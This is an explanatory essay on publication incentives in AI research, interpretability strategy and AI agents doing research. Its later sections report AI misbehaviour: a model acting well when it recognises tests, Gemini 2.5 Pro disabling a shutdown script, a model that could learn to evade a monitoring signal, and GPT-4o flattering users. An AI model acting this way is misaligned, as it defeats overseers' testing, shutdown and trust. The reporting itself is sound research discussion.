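Finding out whether a phenomenon depends on the random seed, the model or the data can take dozens of small experiments, few of which would make a paper on their own. Liu thinks this is a large part of why researchers run so few of them. AI researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, above all NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, rather than in journals. Authors submit a short paper by a fixed date, several reviewers score it, and an area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers, recommends accepting or rejecting it. A few acceptances can decide whether a PhD student gets a research job after graduating.

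### What Liu says gets thrown away

In *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, Liu writes that a paper is publishable if it improves performance or tells a compelling story. One kind of story shows that a phenomenon is universal by demonstrating it in many settings, as Cohen and colleagues did for the edge of stability. The other kind reports something striking and unexpected, such as grokking. An unexplained regularity in one small network, with no practical use, doesn't fit either kind. Liu says he finds many such regularities fascinating but drops them because he can't turn them into papers. He thinks this is why people who list the known phenomena of deep learning keep giving the same few examples.

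He thinks the damage goes beyond the lost observations. Researchers use a toy model until it gives the positive result they wanted, then move on before they understand it. They spend a lot of time packaging the result as a story, and readers can't see how anyone thought of the idea or where to start themselves.

Small findings also fail to reach the people who could use them. Liu imagines researcher A noticing something, B connecting it with an earlier observation, C unifying the two, D working out a theory and E turning the theory into a better algorithm. If A never reports what they noticed, the others have nothing to work on. *Physics of AI* describes the start of a real chain, in which people reproducing grokking noticed sudden spikes in the loss and researchers at Apple went on to write a paper about the spikes.

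The rules of the largest conference partly support Liu's view. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewer handbook defines an ordinary "accept" as a technically solid paper with high potential value in at least one sub-area of AI, or moderate to high impact in several, and with good to excellent evaluation. It gives "limited evaluation" as an example of a reason to reject a solid paper, and a single observation in one toy model has limited evaluation almost by definition. The handbook also forbids "thin slicing", which means splitting one piece of work into several similar papers, and warns that the conference may reject them all. The rule is meant to stop people from gaming the system, but it also discourages researchers from reporting phenomena one at a time.

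Reviewers have good reason to ask for more models and more seeds, however, because a result from one setting may not hold in another, as the later findings about induction heads and the Clock and Pizza networks showed. Liu could answer that the person who notices a phenomenon needn't be the one who tests it everywhere, provided that others hear about it.

Liu describes his own experience, and it is hard to tell how much researchers discard overall, because nobody can inspect a list of phenomena that were never written down. Social scientists have measured a similar loss. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 studies that had all gone through the same programme for survey experiments, so the unpublished ones were known too. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies that found nothing,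 and 60 points more likely to be written up. Researchers gave up on most of the null results before reviewers could reject them. This is close to what Liu describes, but AI researchers have no comparable register of experiments, so his claim about their field still rests on testimony.

### Alchemy and "mathiness"

Similar complaints are much older than Liu's. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted a NeurIPS award for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier, and said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy. He credited alchemists with advances in metallurgy and glass-making, but he didn't want systems that affect healthcare or public debate to be built on alchemy. He asked for more simple experiments and simple theorems.

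One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a popular method that rescales a network's activations during training and usually makes training faster. Its inventors had explained that it reduces "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the inputs to a layer as the earlier layers learn. Rahimi objected that people repeated this explanation without evidence. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested it by adding random noise after the normalisation, so that the inputs to each layer shifted even more than in an ordinary network. The network still trained quickly, which the original explanation doesn't explain. Reviewers had accepted the original paper although its explanation was untested, and three years later NeurIPS accepted the paper that corrected it.

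Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied to Rahimi that useful inventions often come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. His argument justifies building things without a theory, but not publishing untested explanations.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt made the complaint more specific by describing four habits: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify which change caused an improvement, using mathematics to impress rather than clarify (which they called "mathiness"), and using words loosely, especially words with flattering everyday meanings. To illustrate the second, they cited a study by Gábor Melis and colleagues, who carefully tuned the settings of an older kind of language model and found that it beat newer designs. The published gains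 had come largely from better tuning. Lipton and Steinhardt speculated that the field's rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers and poor incentives were to blame.

Simon and colleagues return to mathiness when they advise newcomers to prefer simple findings to difficult theorems. They warn that reviewers may disagree, because conferences tend to reward technical complexity over simplicity. They also describe a pressure to add some engineering benefit to a scientific paper, and they think doing so usually dilutes the science without affecting practice. Following their advice may mean swimming "against the current of academia".

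These are the opinions of 14 people who have been through the system many times, not measurements. An experiment on a related question gives them only limited support. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts, one of which had a meaningless equation added. People tended to rate that abstract higher, but those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not. Most AI reviewers have degrees in those fields. They could still prefer a difficult proof that is correct, which the experiment didn't test.

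### Twenty thousand submissions

Lipton and Steinhardt's worry about growth has become much more pressing since 2018. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that main-track submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports that submissions to CVPR, the main conference on computer vision, rose 24% in one year. The Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網, in *AI研究格局巨變*, reported on an analysis of 5,356 papers accepted to ICLR 2026.

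| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | About 11,600 | About 3,700 | 32% |
| ICML 2025 | About 12,100 | About 3,260 | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | About 19,500 | 5,356 | 27% |
| CVPR 2026 | 16,092 | 4,089 | 25% |

NeurIPS 2025 needed 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs, with one area chair for every 13 papers. The organisers write that growth has made reviewing noisier. They had to rely more on people who volunteered as area chairs, many of whom had never done the job at NeurIPS. New subjects became popular before there were enough experts to review them. To make it harder for authors and reviewers to collude, the organisers relied less on reviewers' own choices of papers and more on software, which probably matched some papers with the wrong people. Some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument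 with the authors, then stayed silent or criticised the paper in private.

NeurIPS nevertheless maintains that its decisions met the standards of earlier years, and that a lack of room at the venue played a negligible part in rejections. The figures are consistent with this. They don't show whether reviewers are harder on partial observations than on other papers, because they don't separate the two and they leave out work that was never submitted. In 2026 NeurIPS began asking authors to label their papers by type of contribution. If it published acceptance rates for each type, outsiders could at least compare the rates for negative results and early ideas with the rest.

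### One paper, two committees

The organisers of NeurIPS have twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers, or 26%. In 2021, when the conference was several times larger, the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees reached different decisions on 23% of them.

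A disagreement of 23% sounds modest because both committees reject most papers. Take 1,000 papers, of which each committee accepts 230. If they disagree about 230, then the first committee accepts 115 that the second rejects, and the second accepts 115 that the first rejects. Half the papers accepted by either committee would therefore have failed with the other. If both drew lots instead, they would disagree about

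2 × 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.354,

or 354 papers, and 77% of the accepted papers would have failed with the other committee. Reviewing is much better than a lottery but still leaves a good deal to luck. If the same proportion held in 2025, a second set of committees would have replaced about 2,600 of the 5,290 accepted papers.

Peer review doesn't seem to have become noisier as submissions grew between 2014 and 2021, which is some evidence that size isn't the cause of the noise. But submissions have more than doubled since 2021.

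Because the organisers chose the papers at random, these experiments are the strongest evidence in this debate. They establish that the choice of reviewers has a large causal effect on whether a paper is accepted. They don't test Liu's claim that reviewers are biased, because they only measure noise. If two committees both rejected every paper reporting an unexplained observation, they would agree perfectly about those papers, and the bias wouldn't show up in the results. Noise might still discourage unusual work if researchers who can't predict the outcome stick to the kind of paper that has succeeded before, but the experiments didn't measure that either.

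Cortes and Lawrence later compared reviewers' scores for papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014 with the papers' citation counts. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This makes it plausible that reviewers also overlook some useful observations, although citations measure attention more than insight.

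### Reviews written by machines

Many reviewers now use language models, which adds another source of error. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford estimated, from changes in the frequency of certain words, that models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. In November 2025 Nature reported that Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, had classed 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely machine-written. Nobody can check individual cases with certainty, but both estimates are too large to be explained by a few reviewers.

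A model trained on past reviews might well reproduce their preferences, including any preference for performance gains and complete stories. This worry is reasonable, but these estimates measure only how often reviewers use such models, not how that use affects decisions.

Language models can also improve reviewing. In a randomised experiment on about 20,000 reviews for ICLR 2025, the organisers had a model send some reviewers private suggestions, such as replacing a vague criticism with a specific one. About 27% of those who received suggestions revised their reviews, and people who compared the versions without knowing which was which found the revised ones more informative. The suggestions had no significant effect on acceptance rates. For 2026, NeurIPS planned an experiment in which each reviewer could use an approved model for some papers but not for others. However, its position-paper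 track, which publishes arguments rather than results, required papers to be substantially human-written, because NeurIPS (2026) saw machine-written submissions as an acute risk to peer review.

### Do very large fields stop changing?

The number of papers could slow understanding even if every review were perfect, because nobody can read them all. Johan Chu and James Evans examined 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 241 subjects in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). As a field published more papers per year, a larger share of its citations went to papers that were already highly cited. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of all citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 5.7% when it published about 100,000. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and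 new papers rarely joined it.

Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers fall back on work they already know, so a new idea has little chance of gradually gaining an audience. That would make Liu's chain from A to E less likely to work, since it depends on B noticing what A has posted. But their evidence is a correlation, and older fields may change less for other reasons, such as having already made the easy discoveries. AI also doesn't clearly fit the pattern. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and within a few years it had displaced earlier designs for language, while conference submissions were growing rapidly.

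### The case for benchmarks

A benchmark is a shared test that scores methods so researchers can compare them. Liu thinks the field pursues these scores as a substitute for understanding, and writes that the success of scaling let it skip a step, which he calls "cognitive debt". The statistician David Donoho takes the opposite view in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024). He attributes the speed of recent progress to three practices that matured together: sharing data, sharing code, and competing on well-defined challenges. A researcher can download a rival's program, run it on the same data within minutes, change one part, and know the same day whether the result is better. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility" and considers it a rare achievement in science.

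Donoho's argument is historical. Fields that adopted all three practices advanced quickly, but they also gained far more computing power and money over the same years, and there is no version of AI without benchmarks for comparison. Simon and colleagues largely accept his account of the progress but describe the training of large models as still "more alchemy than science". The two views are compatible because Donoho is explaining why performance improved, which can happen without anyone understanding the network.

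The habits he praises have helped the study of networks too, for example through shared copies of InceptionV1, GPT-2 small and the Pythia models. Competition on a shared test has also produced results that a field might prefer to avoid. Sparse autoencoders did poorly on part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark when many groups had already invested heavily in them.

But a benchmark can only score answers to a question someone has already defined. Nobody could have written a test for grokking before somebody saw it happen. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed a different standard in *Zoom In*. As Dynamically Typed's *Distill* recounts, they noted that some interpretability researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted to test methods on users. They suggested studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making claims that an experiment could prove false. They then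 made such claims about InceptionV1, for example that particular neurons detect curves. A reader can refute such a claim without a benchmark score, and the claim can be a real finding even if it holds for only one network.

### The phenomena that did get published

Several papers of the kind Liu wants have done well at conferences. A simple experiment showed that image networks can learn randomly assigned labels. The result was uncomfortable for theorists and had no practical use, but the paper won a best-paper award at ICLR in 2017. ICLR also accepted Cohen and colleagues' first paper on the edge of stability in 2021, before anyone could explain the phenomenon. Researchers at OpenAI presented grokking at an ICLR workshop, where the standards are lower than for the main conference, and posted the paper online in January 2022. Within about a year, several groups had published explanations.

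Liu has done well under the system he criticises. He says his paper on superposition and scaling laws was a runner-up for the best-paper award at NeurIPS in 2025. NeurIPS also accepted *The Clock and the Pizza*, his team's study of toy networks.

These cases show that conferences do have room for work whose only benefit is understanding. They are little evidence against Liu's narrower claim that the standard for such work is too high. He names grokking as an example of surprise and the edge of stability as an example of universality, so both papers met that standard. Successful papers alone can't show how many observations failed to meet it.

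A better objection is that researchers don't need a conference's permission to publish. Anyone in the field can post a preprint, a paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, and most AI researchers do. Most of these papers appear on the online archive arXiv, which asks new authors for an endorsement from an established one. Since October 2025, its computer science section has also required peer review for survey articles and position papers, but not for short reports of experiments. NeurIPS lets authors submit papers they have already posted as preprints.

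Liu could therefore have posted every phenomenon he discarded. But a preprint doesn't provide credit, since a hiring committee will usually give little weight to an unreviewed note about an unexplained curve. His complaint is thus mainly about careers. The problem is smaller for people whose jobs don't depend on conference papers, such as many researchers in companies, and these people have created most of the alternatives.

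### Publishing without a conference

The most ambitious alternative was Distill, an online journal that Olah and others started in 2017. It published peer-reviewed articles with interactive diagrams, and its editors valued clear explanation more than new methods. *Zoom In* appeared there and opened a series of short studies of individual circuits, much like the partial findings Liu has in mind. The editors, who were volunteers, suspended the journal in 2021 because they were burning out and had come to doubt that authors needed a journal when they could publish such articles themselves.

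Olah's team at Anthropic did that. Since December 2021 it has published on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, where *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Circuit Tracing* appeared. Between the long papers, the team posts informal updates with preliminary results and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Some are minor points that the team never expects to turn into a paper, the kind Liu says he throws away.

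The site has influenced the study of language models far more than most conference papers, so a lack of formal review hasn't kept people from reading or building on it. The team sometimes invites outside comments, which can serve the same purpose as a good review. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, added an experiment in response to Dehaene and Naccache's objections. But Anthropic chooses the commentators, and no independent editor can reject a paper. Claims can also go a long time without a proper test. The site published the induction heads hypothesis in 2022, and Yin and Steinhardt tested it in 2025. Few university groups could copy this approach, because readers came to the site already knowing Olah's earlier work and Anthropic's name.

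Blog posts take less work to publish than papers. In December 2025 Liu began posting his own observations to make himself write them down, attract collaborators and prepare his course. He asks for experiments that others can reproduce with a single notebook of code on an ordinary processor, and tells readers to expect raw data and incomplete results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also announced its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in a blog post. That post changed how other groups saw the method, which shows that a negative result from a well-known team can reach readers quickly. Chu and Evans's findings give some reason to doubt that an unknown student's post would get the same attention.

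Some researchers publish lists of open questions so that others know which observations would be useful, and so that anyone with a partial answer knows who would want to read it. Neel Nanda published 200 problems in mechanistic interpretability around the start of 2023, many of them small enough for a beginner. In 2026 Simon and colleagues listed ten directions they expect a theory to resolve within a decade, such as predicting the exponents of scaling laws in advance and giving a formal definition of a feature. They keep a longer list online, where readers can discuss it. It's too early to say whether this list will speed up research, and it will still omit phenomena that nobody has thought to ask about.

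### Changing the conferences

Conferences have begun to change their rules. Authors who submit to the main track of NeurIPS in 2026 can label a paper "Negative Results" or "Concept & Feasibility", which is for risky ideas with only preliminary evidence, and reviewers get separate guidance for each. In the handbook, the organisers tell area chairs that "Unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't", and that new approaches can't be expected to match the best existing performance at first. The organisers, who know the review process better than most, are conceding a good part of Liu's complaint. But they also say that the bar for both new categories will be high, so neither is suitable for casual observations.

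The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) goes further. Since 2022 it has asked reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. It doesn't ask them to predict the paper's importance. A careful study of one phenomenon in one small network could meet that standard. NeurIPS (2026) selected 64 TMLR papers, along with 24 from two other journals, to present at its December conference. This gives their authors some of the visibility of a conference paper. For comparison, the main track accepted 5,290 papers the year before.

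TMLR is also the route into a new NeurIPS track for reproducing published results. Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge in 2018, and volunteers, many of them students, each picked a paper and tried to repeat its results. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* explains that such work has always been hard to reward because it offers no new design, dataset or record score. To encourage it, the organisers moved from publication in a small journal to publication in TMLR in 2023, then added a dedicated conference at Princeton in 2025 and an official NeurIPS track in 2026. They ask for papers that test specific claims and extend them to new settings, and they promise to value a well-documented failure as much as a success. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment and limits it to the conference's Sydney site, excluding those in Atlanta and Paris.

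In a 2025 position paper, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argue that conferences regularly publish misleading or mistaken work and have no good way to correct it. They propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track with its own reviewers. Without one, a researcher who finds an error in a prominent paper has to present the correction as a new contribution or post it somewhere less visible. The main risk is that the track would attract personal feuds and trivial objections, so it would need especially careful reviewers, who are already in short supply. The proposal partly overlaps with the reproducibility track, but a critic may want to dispute an explanation even when the experiment behind it can be reproduced exactly, as with batch normalisation.

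Volunteers have also tried checking papers in bulk. ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited people to use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, to test claims in that year's ICML papers and to publish a log for each claim. The project ran from 15 July to 2 August and offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit. Participants had to record their simplifications and failures as well as their results, and an automated judge checked the logs. Studies of toy networks are well suited to this kind of check because $20 of computing time is often enough to repeat the whole experiment.

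## Who does this work, who pays for it, and can AI systems speed it up?

Repeating an experiment on a toy network may cost only $20 in computing time, but the researcher who chooses the experiment and interprets the result also needs an income. The companies with the most money to fund this work also build the models, and they have had good reasons to spend the money on other things.

### Why developers could postpone understanding

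A developer with another $50 million to spend on training can use a scaling law to predict roughly what it will get, such as the 12% cut in avoidable loss from doubling the data in the earlier example. Nobody can make a similar forecast for $50 million spent on finding out how the last model works. The findings might or might not lead to a better design, and if the company publishes them, its rivals benefit too. Companies also have reason to avoid delay, because the median lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index lasts about seven weeks.

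In *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, Liu predicts that the field will have to repay its "cognitive debt" sooner or later, if it isn't doing so already. In February 2026 he gave a reason to expect this soon, based on sorting AI research into five levels. At the lowest level, researchers change settings and look only at performance. At the second, they record more quantities without understanding how these are related, and at the third, they use controlled experiments and toy models to find out. That knowledge would let them work backwards from a desired result to the right settings, and eventually design new kinds of model. Liu writes that the two lowest levels dominated because they worked, but that researchers have now mined the "easy gold".

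He offers no measurements to support this. If there is a debt, it has not yet stopped companies from releasing stronger models since he wrote it. But outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from blind tuning, because closed companies rarely publish the experiments behind it.

Research into how networks work has sometimes had practical benefits. The µP recipe, which came out of the theory of wide networks, lets developers tune the learning rate on a small model instead of a large one. Potts lists several cases from interpretability. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus worked out what the layers of a leading image classifier responded to. They saw that its first layer missed some kinds of pattern, and that it caused distortions because it moved across the picture in steps that were too large. With smaller filters and smaller steps, the network classified images better. Another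 of Potts's cases began when researchers noticed that large vision transformers were using patches of plain background to store general information about the picture. Performance improved when they gave the networks a few blank tokens, called register tokens, to use for storage instead.

In each case, someone found a specific fault in a design that people already used, and fixing it took little effort. However, Potts chose these examples to answer sceptics, and nobody knows whether the same researchers would have done as well by trial and error.

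Customers may also pay for explanations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, legally require an explanation, which rules out models whose decisions nobody can explain. He hopes interpretability will give Anthropic a commercial advantage, and tells competitors who dislike that prospect to invest in interpretability too.

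### How many people, and how much money?

Estimates of how many people study networks are rough. In September 2025, Wiblin wrote in his introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to "hundreds" in five years.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the size of the field more systematically. It lists the organisations known to work on technical AI safety and estimates their staff, arriving at about 600 full-time researchers in 2025, compared with 300 in 2022. This total is too high as an estimate for interpretability because it covers every kind of technical safety work. But it also leaves people out, because the list omitted some organisations, as a reader pointed out, and can easily miss academics who study networks without calling it safety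 research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) breaks the field down by research agenda, but its compilers say they spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of them.

The field is small even by these loose figures. NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers in 2025, and the 600 safety researchers are equal to about 3% of that number. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count of deep learning theorists.

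The two groups have different employers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists affiliations with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, smaller organisations such as Apollo Research, EleutherAI and FAR AI, and universities such as MIT and Harvard. Simon and 13 colleagues wrote the case for learning mechanics. Of these 14 people, 11 list a university affiliation and none lists a leading AI developer. Three work at the Flatiron Institute, the in-house research centre of the Simons Foundation, a private charity. The foundation also funds the Simons collaboration on the physics of learning and neural computation. Simon and colleagues name this collaboration and an institute funded by the US National Science Foundation among the organisations that hold the theory community together. The AI company Imbue paid for the retreat where their paper began.

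Companies don't publish what their interpretability teams cost, so there is no reliable total for spending on this work, but some individual sums are public. The National Science Foundation gave $9 million for the shared facility that runs large open models for researchers. In 2025 Goodfire, a company that wants to build advanced AI systems people can understand, raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic.

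If we assume that each of the 600 technical safety researchers costs $500,000 a year, the whole workforce costs roughly $300 million a year. That might be about as much as one training run for a large model at the low end of the range estimated earlier, which was hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. The $300 million excludes computing, which can be a large expense. Google's work on studying its Gemma models, for example, involved 110 petabytes of data.

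### A full account or a useful tool?

Funders also influence which questions researchers ask. Much of the money for mechanistic interpretability comes from people worried about dangerous AI, who want results before it arrives. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the growing power of models. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI that would reliably find tendencies to deceive or seek power. In April 2025 he expected this within five to ten years, but thought that systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

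That deadline is now close. In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers did not claim that monitoring a model with their Jacobian lens would be enough to catch dangerous plans. Amodei said that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the company had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

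Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had meanwhile lost confidence in the aim of reverse-engineering networks completely. At the end of November 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing that aim and would work on specific safety problems instead, partly because of its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 improving measures of how accurately autoencoders reproduced activations and later realised that it didn't know how much accuracy would be enough for any purpose.

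Its main example of a better approach comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a direction in the activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly suppressed the recognition, so 8% may not be the true rate either, but the increase showed that the 0% result was unreliable. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better at this than the simpler method.

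The team advises researchers to choose a task on which success would be real evidence of progress, start with the methods that take the least effort, and check after about two weeks whether the approach is working. It followed this advice when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and saw that its instruction to finish its mathematics problems conflicted with its instruction to allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown came first, the model always complied, so the team didn't need to examine its activations.

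This is almost the opposite of Liu's advice, which is to play with a toy model until you understand it from every angle, whether or not the result is useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* excludes toy models and GPT-2 small from its list of good places to explore, because their quirks may not occur in advanced models. The experiments on different model sizes partly support both sides. Learning rates and previous-token heads carried over to larger networks, but induction heads mattered much less there than researchers had expected.

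In a comment on the announcement, one reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, least of all within ten years. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries and wants part of the field to continue doing it. But the team thinks researchers already do too much of this work because they enjoy it. It has no figures to support this, and its members disagree about the right balance. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a related worry that once researchers compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever performs best in the comparison, whether or not anyone learns how the model works.

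### The reply from those who want a full account

A few days later Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on sparse language models, defended the larger aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug in a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a debugger shows the program's whole state and can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

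Gao argues that ambitious research can measure its progress by how strict a test its explanations pass, since every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests so far. For example, his post describes the circuit for "John gave a drink to" as more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. His team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity in its sparse models with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and under a slightly stricter test. He acknowledges that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the sparse models were new and built to be readable. He hopes that the same methods will lead to a fully understood model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, and that studying it would make GPT-2 easier to understand.

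Gao admits that fully understanding networks might not be possible. One commenter thinks it isn't, because a model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even a single answer about a model, the commenter argues, requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that would make it wrong, which is the auditor's problem described earlier. Another commenter defends ambitious research by pointing to a limit of pragmatic methods. If developers use a warning signal to decide how to train a model, the model may learn to avoid triggering the signal instead of avoiding the bad behaviour.

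The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Even the critic who considers full understanding unattainable wants ambitious projects to continue, and Nanda's team says it would welcome a complicated method that worked. They disagree mainly about what the next researcher should work on, which depends on how soon dangerous systems will arrive. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues are closer to the pragmatic side, arguing that researchers should judge findings by whether they help people make decisions outside interpretability. Most of the small regularities Liu wants to collect would not meet that standard until someone found a use for them.

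*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes a third option, training specialised AI systems to do the interpreting. Automation would suit Gao's programme particularly well, because tracing thousands of circuits is too much work for a few hundred people.

### What happened when agents tried to do the research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far of whether AI systems can do original research on AI. The test used the questions behind two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so that an agent couldn't look up the answers. One question was how language models represent personas and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a network that makes predictions from tables of data receives data unlike those it trained on. Both questions led the agents to examine the inside of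 a network.

For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and graphics processors for its experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People had to fix one fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing, but they did none of the research engineering. A researcher from each original team reviewed the agent's paper as if for a conference. The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

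The agents had started with ideas much like those of the original teams, but gave them up after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the network, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original study, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning the experiments. They finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

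Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI system had written them. The graders had also already answered the questions in their own way. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced similar results, so the failures were probably not specific to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

The results suggest a division of labour that would suit Liu's programme. Agents could run the many routine experiments needed to check whether a phenomenon persists when the seed, model or data changes, since they did this kind of work well. Researchers would still need to decide when a negative result means little or an odd curve deserves another month of work, because the agents lacked that judgement. If this pattern holds, agents could greatly reduce the effort of testing observations, but they might not help much in noticing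 important ones.

### Agents that explain circuits and find features

Two other studies gave agents narrower interpretability tasks. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small transformers from InterpBench, whose circuits are known. The agent received each model's circuit and had to explain its parts. For each part, it recorded the activity, proposed a role, and tested that role by ablation or patching. If the test failed, it started again.

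The best of four language models assigned 79% of the parts to the correct one of five general roles, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. The agents did less well at describing in words what each part did. The best average score was 0.59, with 1 for a fully correct description and 0.5 for a partly correct one. The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but then designed incomplete tests, wrote code that failed, or never settled the question. When Khan and colleagues tried the method on an addition circuit in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of ten parts correctly. But the agent still had a large head start, because other researchers had already found that circuit.

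Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, asked ten agents to do the searching themselves. For each of 20 concepts, an agent had to find the best match among 131,072 sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. To find the feature for Portuguese, for example, it might compare texts written in Portuguese with English texts about Portuguese. The evaluators then compared its choice with a feature that experts had selected:

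| What the test measures | Best agent | Experts' feature |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the feature responds to the concept, compared with other features | 75.4 | 100 |
| How well it separates the concept from similar or unrelated texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| How much amplifying it makes the model write about the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |

A different agent came first on each test. The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding a feature that accompanies a concept, but much worse at finding one that changes the model's behaviour. They also often misread their own measurements. Part of the gap may be because some of the experts' features came from a public collection of features already known to work for steering.

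Specialised tools have not yet helped agents much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a finding that interpretability agents gained no clear advantage from activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. Agents can also investigate a model through its behaviour alone, and Nanda's team found that studying behaviour was sometimes enough for people too.

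Agents may be better at correcting models than at explaining them. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues showed in August 2026 that agents can mitigate alignment failures, in which a model behaves in ways its developers don't want. But a developer can correct a behaviour without knowing what caused it, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o flattered its users.

### Will AI understand itself before people do?

If agents keep improving, a developer has another reason to postpone trying to understand its networks, because next year's models might do the work for much less money. Simon and colleagues discuss the stronger argument that building a theory now is pointless because AI will understand itself before people understand it.

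They reply first that theory is already useful and will become more so, which means that work done now can be useful before any such system exists. This is true of the rules for scaling learning rates, but those remain the exception. They also think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory, and they expect the breakthroughs to come from people working with AI. The experiments with agents support this view for now, since the agents needed someone else to judge when a question was worth pursuing. But the technology is changing fast, and evidence from models released in 2026 can't support the forecast for long.

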